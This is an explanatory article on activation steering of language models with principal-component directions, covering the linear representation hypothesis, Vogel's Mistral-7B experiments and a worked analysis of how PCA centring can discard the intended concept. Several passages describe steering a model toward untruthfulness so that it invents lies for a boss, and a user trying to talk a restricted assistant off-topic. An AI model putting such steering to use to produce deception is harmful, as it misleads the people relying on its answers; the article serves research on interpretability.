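# Steering a language model with principal-component directions: what it shows about how concepts are represented

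## Activations, directions and the idea of adding a concept

Activation steering changes what a large language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. To steer with a concept such as honesty, an experimenter computes a list of numbers meant to represent that concept in a particular model, then adds the list to the model's activations. Adding it should make the output more honest, and subtracting it should make the output less so. A popular version uses principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to compute the list from pairs of prompts, one describing an honest person and the other an untruthful one.

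People who see steering work often conclude that if adding one fixed list of numbers can make a model more or less honest, the model must store honesty as a straight-line direction in some space. To judge that inference, one has to know what the numbers are and what adding them to the model's activations does.

### What a model computes for each token

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each next token from those before it. Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this design in a form that suits steering well. The model first looks up each token's embedding, which is a vector, or ordered list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). Each layer has an attention part, which carries information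 from one token's position to another's, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Each part computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it.

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. At any depth it equals the original embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added, and after the last layer the model converts it into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. An activation, or hidden state, is the value of the residual stream for one token at one layer. It is a list of numbers, which may have a few hundred entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. In GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters that appears often in this literature, it has 1,600.

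Since the layers communicate by adding to a shared sum, an experimenter can add a vector to it too, and later layers will take that vector as input just as they take the contributions of earlier layers. The vector stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues also point out that rotating the whole space and adjusting the model's matrices to match would leave its behaviour exactly the same. There is therefore no particular reason to expect any single number in the list, such as the 412th, to stand for honesty, and it makes more sense to look for directions that combine many numbers.

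### Reading and pushing with three numbers

Suppose each activation in a toy model is a list of three numbers, and the activation for one token is h = (2, 1, −3). An experimenter has decided that honesty corresponds to the vector v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1 because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The vector (6, 8, 0) is ten times as long but has the same direction.

The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the results:

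h · v = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + (−3) × 0 = 2

When v has length 1, the dot product of h and v is the distance that h extends along v. It is zero if h is at right angles to v, and negative if h extends in the direction opposite to v. To use v as a measure of honesty, the experimenter computes this number for many texts and checks whether it is higher for the honest ones.

Steering is plain addition. With a coefficient of 3, the new activation is

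h + 3v = (2 + 1.8, 1 + 2.4, −3) = (3.8, 3.4, −3)

and its dot product with v is 5, exactly 3 more than before. A coefficient of −3 would bring it down to −1. To ablate the direction, the experimenter subtracts 2v, which gives (0.8, −0.6, −3). The dot product is now 0 and everything at right angles to v is as it was.

Adding v raises the reading by simple arithmetic, and this would be true of any v, even one drawn at random. Only an experiment can show whether the later layers turn the altered activation into different text, and whether the difference has anything to do with honesty.

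### The first principal component

One way to find v is principal component analysis (PCA). If a few hundred seeds spill from a cart on a straight road running north-east, they lie in a long, narrow band along the road, with some scatter to either side. PCA takes the average position of the seeds and finds the line through it along which they spread out most. This line, which runs along the road, is the first principal component. The second is the direction at right angles to the first that has the most remaining spread, which here is across the road. Someone who knew only how far along the road each seed lay would know most of the information about its position.

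PCA finds the line along which the data are most spread out, whatever caused the spread. It doesn't determine which way along the line is forward, so the experimenter has to decide that afterwards.

In steering, the points are usually difference vectors. The experimenter runs both prompts of each contrastive pair through the model and subtracts one activation from the other. If the prompts in each pair differ only in honesty, the experimenter hopes that the differences fall mostly along one line and that this line has to do with honesty. Averaging the difference vectors is a simpler alternative to PCA, but it rests on different assumptions and can give a different answer. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, observe that PCA has to compare amounts of spread in different directions, so its answer depends on how one measures length. If a surveyor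 recorded the seeds' east–west positions in feet and their north–south positions in miles, the widest spread would seem to run almost due east, but the average position would still be the same spot on the ground.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Steering with directions is based on the linear representation hypothesis. A 2022 paper by Elhage and others gives its best-known wording: "Neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space." *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, gives much the same definition in terms of high-level semantic concepts. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses cats as an example. Inputs about cats tend to produce activations that have a large dot product with a direction for furriness, another for pointed ears and many more, so these activations end up near one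 another in the space. One activation can therefore carry scores for many features at once.

If the hypothesis holds for honesty, it explains why the dot product in the toy example recovers the score and why adding the vector raises it. But the one-line definition doesn't specify whether the hypothesis covers every feature or only some. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue that a claim of this sort is well defined only when it specifies the model, the layer, the exact feature and the test data. Their searches found 2 new papers using the term in 2022, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. They judge that a substantial share of this work assumes the hypothesis to justify its methods and does not test it.

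### From word arithmetic to activation addition

The idea is older than transformers. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) studied the word vectors that a recurrent neural network learned by predicting words in broadcast news. They found that pairs of words with the same relation tended to differ by roughly the same vector. Subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave a point very close to "queen". To test this, they wrote 8,000 grammatical analogy questions, such as *see* is to *saw* as *return* is to what, and took as the answer the word whose vector pointed most nearly in the predicted direction. With their best vectors, they got 39.6% right, compared with a small fraction of a percent for guessing. The score was 62.2% for verbs and 23.9% for adjectives.

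The regularity was real but patchy. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a later and widely used set of word vectors, had a reported accuracy of 75% on analogies but fell below 30% on a larger benchmark from 2016. Even for single words, how linear the representation looked depended greatly on which relations were tested.

A word vector of this kind is the same wherever the word occurs, whereas a transformer's activation depends on all the text before it. By 2016, researchers had shown that arithmetic could also work on the internal states of image generators, for example by shifting them along one direction to put a smile on a face. Some early steering methods for language models used optimisation to search for each vector. Instead of this search, the method introduced in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), called activation addition,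 needs only a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The experimenter runs both through the model, subtracts one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer, multiplies the difference by a coefficient (typically below 15), and adds the result at the same layer while the model processes a new prompt. Adding the vector changed the model's continuation of "I hate you because" from an insult to a declaration of love.

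They also found that adding a "wedding" vector at the best layer of GPT-2-XL raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%. That is a large effect, but the model was already four years old, and the test concerned a topic, which a word count can detect, rather than a concept like honesty, which would be harder to score.

Abstract concepts of that kind became prominent in October 2023, when *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan et al., 2023) applied similar arithmetic to honesty, power-seeking, emotion and other topics that interest safety researchers, mainly in open chat models such as LLaMA-2. It replaced the single pair with a set of examples, typically between 5 and 128, took the difference vectors, and used their first principal component as a "reading vector". Later demonstrations take their PCA recipe from this paper. The same vector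 could be used to measure the concept, by taking its dot product with an activation, or to control it, by adding the vector to the activation.

### Fixed weights, changed activations

A model's weights are numbers learned in training and stored in the model file. Its activations are temporary numbers that it computes from the weights and the text on each run. Fine-tuning changes the weights and so produces a new model. Steering changes only the activations, so it requires no retraining. Once the experimenter stops adding the vector, the model runs as it did before. Steering also differs from prompting, because the text the model receives can stay the same. One method in Zou and colleagues' paper does involve training, because it fine-tunes small add-on matrices to imitate the effect of a vector.

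Adding a vector halfway through a run requires software that can access the activations at that point. A company's chat service, which accepts and returns text, does not provide this access. A model with open weights does, because users run every layer on their own machines. The owner of a closed model can also steer it. Lee and colleagues cite Anthropic, which in 2024 increased the activation of a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature inside Claude 3 Sonnet and got text related to the bridge. Claude 3 Sonnet is the only closed commercial model in their table of evidence for and against the hypothesis. Outsiders' knowledge of steering comes mostly from open models, many of them small.

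### Three claims

A successful demonstration tends to leave people believing several things at once. It helps to pull them apart.

1. **The reading claim.** The dot product of an activation with the direction shows whether the concept is present.
2. **The steering claim.** Adding the direction changes the model's behaviour in the way the concept would lead one to expect.
3. **The representation claim.** The direction is how the model itself represents the concept, so that later layers rely on it whenever the concept matters.

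*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) draws a similar distinction between three senses of "linear representation". In the first, the differences between all pairs such as king and queen lie along a common direction. In the second, a linear formula can measure the concept. In the third, adding a vector changes the concept without changing other concepts. This third condition is stricter than what most steering demonstrations test. For example, a vector that made a model more honest but also more cheerful and worse at arithmetic would steer honesty without meeting this condition.

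The reading claim can hold when the representation claim fails. Park and colleagues give the example of a body of text in which the French passages are disproportionately about men. A probe (a simple classifier fitted to activations) could use signs of maleness to help detect French. It would score well on similar text but be a poor guide to how the model represents French. The model may also use a different concept from the one the experimenter has in mind. Lee and colleagues describe a 2023 study of a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black versus white pieces reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, which looked like evidence against a linear representation. Probes for "my piece" versus "your piece" reached 99%, which showed that the model did represent the pieces linearly, but by player rather than by colour.

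A direction that can be used to read a concept from a model's activations also may not steer the model. Yao and colleagues stress that a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of object, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. They respond differently to a change of units. A steering vector behaves like a displacement, whose number grows from 10 to 32.8 when metres are converted to feet. A probe behaves like a price per unit of length, which shrinks from 10 dollars per metre to about 3.05 dollars per foot. Park and colleagues proved that the two can be made to coincide, given certain assumptions and a special way of measuring angles, and they reported supporting experiments on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. However, the proof covers only the model's last layer, as Lee and colleagues point out, and steering is usually applied at earlier layers.

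Zou and colleagues used one vector for both reading and steering, but acknowledged that what works for reading may not work for steering. They described four kinds of experiment. Correlation experiments check whether the reading predicts the concept, including on unfamiliar data. Manipulation experiments stimulate or suppress the direction and look for a change in behaviour. Termination experiments remove the direction and measure what the model can no longer do. Recovery experiments remove the concept completely, put the direction back, and measure how much of the ability returns. Correlation experiments bear on the reading claim, and manipulation experiments bear on the steering claim. Testing the representation claim, that the model depends on the direction in its ordinary work, requires something like termination and recovery experiments. By their own description, Zou and colleagues ran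 mainly correlation and manipulation experiments.

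## Demonstrations on a single open model

Zou and colleagues released their code with their paper, so anyone with a suitable graphics card could try manipulation experiments. Theia Vogel, a programmer, built on that code to make *repeng* (2024), a Python library that computes a steering vector in about a minute. In January 2024 she described her experiments with it in a blog post, *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*. Zou and colleagues had concentrated on safety topics, but Vogel wanted to know what else the method could do and how it compared with writing a better prompt. In February, Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, called her examples "very convincing".

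### How Vogel made an honesty vector

She used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a 7-billion-parameter chat model that Mistral AI released in September 2023. She began with a template for instructing the model to pretend to be an "honest" or "untruthful" person "making statements about the world". After each version, she put the beginning of a factual statement, as though the model had already started its answer. She took the statements, about 300 simple facts, from Zou and colleagues' files.

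She cut every statement at many points. A statement that starts "The Earth's" gave one pair of prompts ending in "The", another ending in "The Earth", and so on, one token at a time. She always left off the last few tokens so that the model would have something to complete. A 15-token statement gives nine pairs this way.

Both prompts in a pair end in the same words, so any difference between their activations at the last token must come from the earlier instruction, which attention has carried forward. Because the endings vary so much from pair to pair, the persona should be the only thing the differences have in common. But the pairs are less varied than their number suggests, since they all use the same template and the same two adjectives. The untruthful prompts also continue with true statements, just as the honest ones do, so the two sides differ only in how they instruct the model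 to behave.

Vogel ran the prompts through the model and recorded the activation at the last token after each layer. For each pair, she subtracted the "untruthful" activation from the "honest" one, then took the first principal component of the differences at each layer. She calls the resulting list of directions, one per layer, a control vector. Running the prompts took 48 seconds, and fitting the components for 31 layers took another 20.

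To steer, the library adds these directions at every token in 13 of the model's 32 layers, roughly the 16th to the 28th. The user chooses one coefficient for all 13 layers, positive for "honest" and negative for "untruthful". The 13 additions accumulate in the residual stream, so a coefficient of 2 here can't be compared with the same coefficient in an experiment that adds a vector at only one layer.

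### One question at six strengths

Vogel tested the vector on a question from Zou and colleagues' paper. The question puts the model in the position of an employee who is late for work after partying until very late and doesn't want to lose the job. The model has to say what it would tell the boss instead of the real reason. A coefficient of 0 means no steering.

| Coefficient | The model's answer |
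|---|---|
| −2 | The sky was green today, it went out on the moon, and it has a secret weapon in its pocket (a pencil) |
| −1.5 | The party was a work event, and it had to stay late to finish important projects |
| −0.3 | It stayed out much later than planned at a social gathering |
| 0 | It stayed up much later than intended because of unforeseen circumstances |
| 2 | It would be honest, explain the situation and apologise |
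| 3 | One global pandemic has caused another, which has caused another, in sentences that keep repeating |

The negative half of the table fits the label well. At −1.5 the model told a lie that an employee might tell. At −2 it claimed to have been on the moon, a lie too absurd to help anyone keep a job, and Vogel remarked that the vector was "a little strong" at that setting. The stronger setting therefore did not make the deception more skilful. The answer does suit the persona in the template, an untruthful person making statements about the world.

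If honesty means telling the boss what happened, the six answers are not in order of honesty. The answer at strength 2 contains a declaration of honesty but no mention of the party or even the late night, so the boss would learn less from it than from the unsteered answer. The answer at −0.3 was steered towards dishonesty, yet it is franker than the unsteered one because it mentions a social gathering. Vogel calls it slightly sanitised but essentially true. One answer at each strength is too few to tell whether this irregularity comes from the vector or from chance differences in wording.

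At 3 the text breaks down into repetition, even though Vogel had turned on a setting that makes the model less likely to reuse tokens, partly to limit this kind of damage. She found that steering strongly toward honesty consistently made this model bring up the pandemic. She wondered whether the cause was superposition, in which a model packs more concepts into a space than the space has dimensions, so that their directions overlap. She also suggested that the model might have learned to associate honesty with the pandemic, but she tested neither idea.

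### Other vectors and what went wrong with them

Vogel made her other vectors the same way, with a new template and pair of descriptions each time. To demonstrate a happiness vector, she asked the model what being an AI feels like. The unsteered model denied having feelings. With the vector added, it called being an AI "absolutely fantastic" and compared it to a party. With the vector subtracted, it said it did not have feelings as humans do, then complained in the next sentence of "feeling worthless and unappreciated". The vector changed the mood as intended in both directions, but it also changed the model's claims about its own nature, which are a separate matter from mood. It therefore did badly by the standard of Park and colleagues' third sense of linear representation, which requires a vector to change one concept without changing others.

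The left-wing vector came from prompts about a left-wing and a right-wing person. When asked who it was, the unsteered model gave its name and its maker. With the vector added, it called itself "a systemic oppression and inequality distributional wealth exploiter". The words belong to left-wing criticism of capitalism, but a left-wing person would be unlikely to call themselves an exploiter. With the vector subtracted, the model described itself as an efficient "Chinese-American rookie" who follows the rules and works well in a team, and it expressed no political views. In this case, adding the vector seems to have changed the model's vocabulary much more than its point of view, and subtracting it did not produce the expected right-wing speaker.

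To make a vector for time, Vogel contrasted a person from the far future with one from the distant past, then asked the model for a recent scientific breakthrough. Without steering, the answer was AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. With steering towards the future, the answer described AI systems that would reach successive milestones in 2035, 2045 and 2055, but still presented them as a recent breakthrough. With steering towards the past, the answer was that researchers at the University of Oxford had discovered a new Roman-made heaven called "Aetorvallum", a word Vogel could not find. The vector added ancient material, but the answer kept Oxford and the style of a modern science report.

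The self-awareness vector had a different fault. It was built from the descriptions "self-aware, with deep self-knowledge" and "un-self-aware, with no self-knowledge". With the vector added, the model falsely described itself as an advanced AI system for understanding human emotions. Vogel concluded that the direction had become entangled with emotion. Other wordings did no better. Mentioning mindfulness made the model talk like a therapist, and mentioning enlightenment made it talk like a keen meditator. PCA finds whatever varies most between the two sets of activations, which may not be just the concept the experimenter named. In human writing about self-knowledge, that variation may well include a lot about feelings.

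The wording of the prompts also mattered for the psychedelic vector that gave the post its title. They contrast "high on psychedelic drugs" with "sober from psychedelic drugs". Vogel chose the odd second phrase because "sober" alone would have suggested alcohol. In the library's documentation, she asks for a one-sentence pitch for a TV show with the vector at three strengths. At 1, the model pitched a coherent show full of vibrant colours and mesmerising patterns. At 2.2, it started similarly, then broke down into broken characters and a long row of the letter "o". At −2.2, it pitched a show about a serious young journalist who makes facts understandable to the public.

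The creative vector had an effect that a list of related words would not easily explain. Vogel gave the model the opening of a story about an idol. Both the unsteered model and the model with the vector subtracted wrote about fans of a pop star. With the vector added, the model wrote about white-robed worshippers of a mysterious figure called X, and Vogel thought this story held its tension better. She makes clear that this is her taste, and she knew which version she was reading.

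### The same lie from a prompt

To compare steering with prompting, Vogel removed the vector and put the untruthful persona sentence from her template before the late-for-work question. The unsteered model generated an excuse about a family emergency and staying up late to work on important tasks, which is much the same kind of lie as the one at −1.5. The only oddity was that the emergency had kept the speaker from attending the party instead of work. One sentence of instruction was enough to produce this behaviour, which is unsurprising because the vector came from prompts containing that sentence.

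She saw the vector's advantage over a prompt as its adjustable strength. The coefficient can take any value, but it isn't obvious how to reword a prompt to make the lie a little milder or much wilder. In her account, the paired prompts set the direction and the coefficient sets how far to move along it. She did not try graded wordings such as "slightly untruthful", so her comparison shows that the coefficient is convenient, but not whether prompts could cover the same range.

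Vogel also argued that a user would find a vector harder to override than a prompt, because the vector acts on every token. In her example, the model's instructions were to act as a car dealership's assistant and refuse unrelated questions. A user asked for the seventh planet and insisted that the question was about cars. The unsteered model answered Saturn, which is off-topic and wrong. With a vector for caring only about cars and the dealership, the model described "the seventh car in our inventory", a 2018 "Ford Must". It stayed on the subject of cars, but it answered a different question instead of refusing as instructed.

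### The prison question

Near the end of the post, Vogel presents a result that she could not explain. She told the model that someone had asked "How can I avoid going to prison?" and had it judge whether that person had honest intentions. Without steering, the model answered that the person's intentions might not be entirely honest, since the question could imply a wish to do something illegal. With the honesty vector added, it answered that the person had an honest intention to learn ways to avoid prison. With the vector subtracted, it answered no, because an honest person would have asked how to behave lawfully.

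The same vector, which came from instructions about how the model itself should behave, also changed the model's opinion of somebody else. If the vector controlled only how truthfully the model speaks, there would be no reason for it to improve the model's opinion of a stranger. Vogel asked whether such vectors change a model's intentions or only make words related to the topic more likely, and left the question open. The late-for-work answers don't settle it either, because at positive strengths they repeatedly use the word "honest", which both explanations would predict.

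### What a few outputs can establish

The design has several weaknesses. Vogel usually shows one output for each setting, on a question that she picked. Nobody scored the outputs, and readers see the vector's label before the text, which makes it easy to find honesty or laziness in it. She also chose deterministic decoding, in which the model always produces its most probable next token. The same vector and prompt therefore always give the same text, but readers can't see how probable the alternatives were, so a lie that the model would have produced 51 times in 100 with random sampling looks the same as one that it would have produced every time.

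The vector may not be repeatable. Bamdad, a user of the library, reports in *Two bugs in repeng* that its PCA step uses a randomised algorithm with no fixed starting point, so identical prompts give a different vector on each run. The difference was too small to notice for strong concepts, but the cosine between vectors from different runs fell to between 0.52 and 0.90 for weak or abstract ones. A cosine of 1 would mean the same direction, and 0.52 is an angle of about 59 degrees. This is one user's report, and it doesn't cover how stable Vogel's honesty vector was. Still, honesty and self-awareness are abstract concepts, so a different run might have given her different examples.

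The most serious omission is a comparison with random vectors of the same length. A large enough push in any direction will disrupt a model, so some of the strange text might have nothing to do with the concept. Vogel's post contains only an informal substitute, the results for other concepts. The happiness vector produced party talk and the psychedelic vector produced colours and patterns, so not every push makes this model lie to its boss. That argument works only for outputs with a recognisable subject. The pencil that was a secret weapon and the endless pandemic might instead be signs of general disruption to the model.

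An existence proof requires only one good case, however, and Vogel has several. They show that, for this model, a fixed list of numbers can imitate the effect of an instruction to be untruthful. This was not obvious beforehand, because the effect could reasonably have been thought too complicated to imitate that way. Vogel computed the honesty vector from the openings of plain factual statements, yet it turned an apology to a boss into a believable lie, with no instruction to be untruthful in the prompt and no change to the weights. Her notebooks are published, so readers can run them to check the results.

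This supports the weakest form of the steering claim, that some direction changes behaviour in roughly the expected way on at least some prompts, but it does not show how many. Vogel notes that she had not yet tried using her vectors to measure anything, so the reading claim remains untested. The representation claim is also untested, because she never removed the direction to see whether the model depends on it.

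### Later demonstrations on open models

The library gained features after the post. Its version history, reproduced on Safety CLI's page *Repeng*, includes arithmetic on vectors, a second PCA option described as more accurate than the default, and support for sparse autoencoders, another tool for finding directions. Users can export a vector to llama.cpp, a program that runs compressed models on ordinary computers. Vogel's documentation warned that training did not work on mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some of the model's parts. This restriction matters because many of the largest open models now have this design.

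Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich (2025) took the same approach in *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering*, looking for a reasoning vector in Mistral's 7-billion-parameter chat model and measuring its effect on accuracy. They contrasted the model's activations on problems it solved with its activations on either problems it got wrong or strings of random characters, then added the first principal component at the middle layer. The vector raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but at a negative coefficient. PCA leaves the sign of a direction open, so the negative coefficient may mean only that the vector happened to point away from good reasoning. If the vector pointed towards good reasoning, the model improved when its activations were moved in the opposite direction, and "reasoning vector" would be a poor name. Accuracy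 also rose and fell unevenly as the coefficient changed.

A vector derived from a different task, which involved simple deductions such as which animal a mouse fears, raised the GSM8K score by almost the same amount. Højer and colleagues take this as a sign that the vector captures something common to reasoning tasks. When the contrast was random characters, the vector might also capture the difference between ordinary text and noise.

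In *Dialz*, Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke (2025) introduced another Python library that uses PCA by default. They tested it on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, the model Vogel had used, with pairs of sentences from a collection of stereotypes. They ran 150 prompts designed to bring out stereotypes, repeated everything five times, and had GPT-4o rate each answer from 1 (least stereotypical) to 10. Steering lowered the average rating from 7.1 to 2.2 for race, from 6.5 to 4.3 for gender and from 6.3 to 3.2 for religion. It did at least slightly better than asking for fairness in the prompt.

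Those are large effects over many prompts, which Vogel's post lacked. But the rating covers only one quality. In the example Siddique and colleagues print, someone asks for a story about a stereotypical black man, and the steered model responds with a short lecture on the harm of stereotypes. Such a lecture gets a low rating even though the model has written no story. The experiment also compared steering only with no steering and with prompting, not with adding a random vector.

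Vogel returned to the method in late 2025 with a larger model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. In another post on her site, *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, she made a "cat" vector and a "bread" vector by contrasting requests to talk about the concept with requests to talk about anything. She added each vector at 22 middle layers with a strength of 20 and asked the model what it was thinking about. It described cats in one case and bread in the other. Cats and bread are topics rather than abstract concepts, and she again shows one output for each.

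In that post, she mainly wanted to know whether the model could detect the steering, and the experiment grew into a paper with proper controls. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) used nine concepts, including truth, love and death, and computed each vector with ten random seeds. They steered the model only while it processed the first part of a conversation, then removed the vector and asked the model whether someone had injected a thought. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model could detect an injected thought, the average probability of "yes" was 39.9% after steering and 0.8% without it. Without the document, the figures were 0.3% and 0.2%.

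They then replaced the concept vectors with random noise of the same length, and the probability of "yes" barely changed. The Mistral experiments lacked this control, which shows that the effect depended on the vectors' direction as well as their length. Steering also left the answers to plain factual questions almost unchanged. But on questions that the model tends to get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, it shifted the answer by as much as 25.8 percentage points, so it still caused some general disturbance.

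Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also had the model choose the injected concept from a list. Under the most favourable prompt, readings from one of the model's last layers identified programming 99.9% of the time, death 89% and truth 86%. The readings never identified cats or bread, although adding the cat vector while the model was writing reliably made it talk about cats.

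## What the first principal component picks out

The Mistral demonstrations relied on a direction that PCA found in a set of difference vectors. How closely such a direction relates to the intended concept depends on details that demonstrations rarely mention, such as whether the experimenter always subtracted the two activations in the same order. Some choices make PCA discard the part of the data that the experimenter wanted.

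### From prompts to a reading vector

Zou and colleagues call their procedure Linear Artificial Tomography, by analogy with brain scanning. They apply it to what they call concepts and functions. A concept is something a text can have more or less of, such as truthfulness or happiness. A function is something the model does, such as lying or seeking power.

For a concept such as truthfulness, the experimenter puts each of a set of texts into a template that asks the model to consider the amount of truthfulness in the text and ends just where the model would state that amount. For a function, the experimenter runs the same text under two instructions, one to perform the function and one not to, as Vogel did with her honest and untruthful personas.

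1. Divide the texts into pairs.
2. Run each text through the model and record its activation at a chosen layer, normally at the last token.
3. Subtract one activation in each pair from the other, and normalise the difference.
4. Run PCA on the normalised differences and keep the first principal component as the reading vector.
5. Use labels to decide which way along the component means more of the concept.

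Zou and colleagues don't define "normalise". If it means dividing each difference by its own length, every pair has equal weight, so a few pairs with very large differences can't dominate the result.

For concepts, Zou and colleagues found that random pairs often worked well enough, though pairs that differed more in the concept tended to give more consistent results. This is because when half the texts are true and half are false, about half of the random pairs contain two true texts or two false ones, and the differences within those pairs have nothing to do with truth. Pairing every true text with a false one doubles the concept's contribution to the spread of the differences. If the two texts are also alike in topic and style, the subtraction cancels those similarities.

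Random pairing has no such benefit. The difference between two independently drawn activations has exactly twice the covariance of a single activation so, leaving normalisation aside, PCA on the differences between random pairs finds, on average, the same direction as PCA on the activations themselves.

### Where the labels come in

Zou and colleagues call their method unsupervised, meaning that it finds the direction without labels. For concepts, this is true of the first four steps. PCA takes a set of differences, with no information about which text was true, and returns a line. Zou and colleagues then use labels to choose which way along the line is "true" and which layer to use. In one test on truthfulness, they made both choices with only 25 labelled examples from a set of science exam questions. But the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 has 32 layers, so the choice of layer could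 affect the result a good deal.

The description fits functions less well. The texts come from general collections of instructions and have no labels for honesty, but the experimenter has written "honest" into one prompt of each pair and "dishonest" into the other. The experimenter therefore knows which activation is which, and could subtract them in the same order each time and average the differences. Zou and colleagues class this method, the mean difference, as supervised. They later compared it with PCA and three other estimators in steering experiments.

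One proposed advantage of working without labels is that the direction can't inherit annotators' biases. That could be important for concepts that people can't label reliably, but it matters much less for an honest and an untruthful persona, which take no effort to label.

### How centring can remove the concept

Suppose the experimenter always subtracts in the same order, honest minus untruthful. Let d be the difference vector for one pair and m the mean of d over all pairs. If the persona is the only thing that differs consistently between the two prompts, its effect should appear mainly in m. The difference vectors also vary from pair to pair, and their covariance matrix S describes this variation. S has the variance of each entry on its diagonal and the covariances between entries elsewhere.

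Take any direction u of length 1 and measure how far each difference extends along it. For any set of numbers, the average square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

average of (d · u)² = (m · u)² + variance of d · u

Uncentred PCA chooses the u that makes the left-hand side as large as possible. Ordinary PCA is centred. It first subtracts m from every vector, which removes the term (m · u)², and then chooses the u with the largest variance. In matrix notation, uncentred PCA finds the top eigenvector of mmᵀ + S, and centred PCA finds the top eigenvector of S alone. (An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches without turning, and the top one is the one it stretches most.)

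Centred PCA discards the shift that all the pairs share. It finds the direction in which the pairs differ most from one another, which may be unrelated to the persona.

Centring did no harm in the spilled-seeds example because the aim was only to find the road's direction. With difference vectors, position also matters. Zero means that the two prompts produced the same activation, and the distance from zero to the middle of the cloud is the size of the average effect of changing the prompt.

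For functions, Zou and colleagues avoid the problem by multiplying the difference for pair i by (−1)ⁱ, so the differences alternate between honest minus untruthful and untruthful minus honest. Their mean is then close to zero, and centring removes almost nothing. Reversing a vector doesn't change the left-hand side of the equation, because (−d · u)² = (d · u)². Centred PCA on the alternating differences therefore gives almost the same answer as uncentred PCA on the originals. For concepts, pairing texts at random has the same effect, because the order within each pair is random too.

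Uncentred PCA keeps the shared shift m, but its first component may still point in another direction. If the variation around m were equal in all directions, the first component would lie exactly along m, but real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. When m lies along an eigenvector of S, the first component lies along m only if the squared length of m plus the variance along m is greater than the variance in every direction at right angles to m. The space has thousands of dimensions, and unrelated variation along any one direction could be large enough to prevent this.

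### Four difference vectors

Suppose activations have only two entries. The first represents the concept, and the second represents a nuisance, such as formality, which is sometimes greater in the honest text and sometimes in the untruthful one. Four pairs give the differences

(4, 2), (2, 2), (4, −2), (2, −2)

The mean is (3, 0), which lies along the concept axis. The average square is (16 + 4 + 16 + 4)/4 = 10 for the first entry and 4 for the second. The products of the two entries sum to zero, so the two axes are the eigenvectors. The concept axis has the larger average square, so it is the first component of uncentred PCA.

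Subtracting the mean leaves (1, 2), (−1, 2), (1, −2) and (−1, −2). The variance is 1 along the concept axis and 4 along the nuisance axis, so the first component of centred PCA lies along the nuisance axis, perpendicular to the concept. An experimenter who used this vector to steer for honesty would instead add formality.

Reversing every second pair gives (4, 2), (−2, −2), (4, −2) and (−2, 2). The mean shrinks to (1, 0), but doesn't reach zero because there are so few pairs. The variances are 9 and 4, so the first component of centred PCA is now the concept direction.

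The outcome also depends on how large the nuisance is and how much the concept's effect varies between pairs. All three sets of differences in this table have a mean of (3, 0).

| First entry | Second entry | Average squares | Variances | Uncentred PCA finds | Centred PCA finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 2 | 2 or −2 | 10 and 4 | 1 and 4 | concept | nuisance |
| 4 or 2 | 4 or −4 | 10 and 16 | 1 and 16 | nuisance | nuisance |
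| 6 or 0 | 2 or −2 | 18 and 4 | 9 and 4 | concept | concept |

When the nuisance is 4 or −4, both versions of PCA fail to find the concept, and alternating the pairs doesn't help. When the concept's effect is 6 in some pairs and 0 in others, even the centred version finds it, because the concept now varies more than the nuisance does.

In these examples the concept and the nuisance are unrelated, but if only (4, 2) and (2, −2) remain, the pair with the stronger concept also has more of the nuisance. The mean is still (3, 0), but the uncentred component is about 17 degrees away from it and the centred component about 63 degrees. A component can therefore contain enough of the concept to steer a model and still include something else.

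### What the software computes

Zou and colleagues' formula alternates the pairs, but many people use other programmers' adaptations of their software. One adaptation, Floyed's (2024) *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.repe_utils.rep_readers*, subtracts the mean from the vectors it receives, then passes them to the PCA routine in scikit-learn, a standard Python library. That routine also centres its input, according to the documentation reproduced on a University of Bremen page. Because this code always centres the vectors, the result depends on whether an earlier part of the program has mixed the order of the pairs. The same file contains a mean-difference method and a method that returns random directions, which an experimenter could use as a control.

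The "pca_diff" option in Vogel's library *repeng* runs PCA on positive minus negative activations. Bamdad shows that the resulting vector can contain nothing about the positive prompt. Bamdad kept the positive prompt fixed at "Tell me about oceans." and used a list of unrelated words as the negative prompts. The positive activation was the same in every pair, so centring removed it and left only the variation among the negative activations. At every layer, the resulting vector matched the first principal component of the negative activations alone, with a cosine of 1.000 apart from sign.

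Bamdad also compared vectors from separate halves of the data. Their cosine similarity was about 0.1 to 0.4 with "pca_diff" and about 0.98 with the mean difference. Bamdad makes no claim about the library's normal use, in which both prompts vary from pair to pair.

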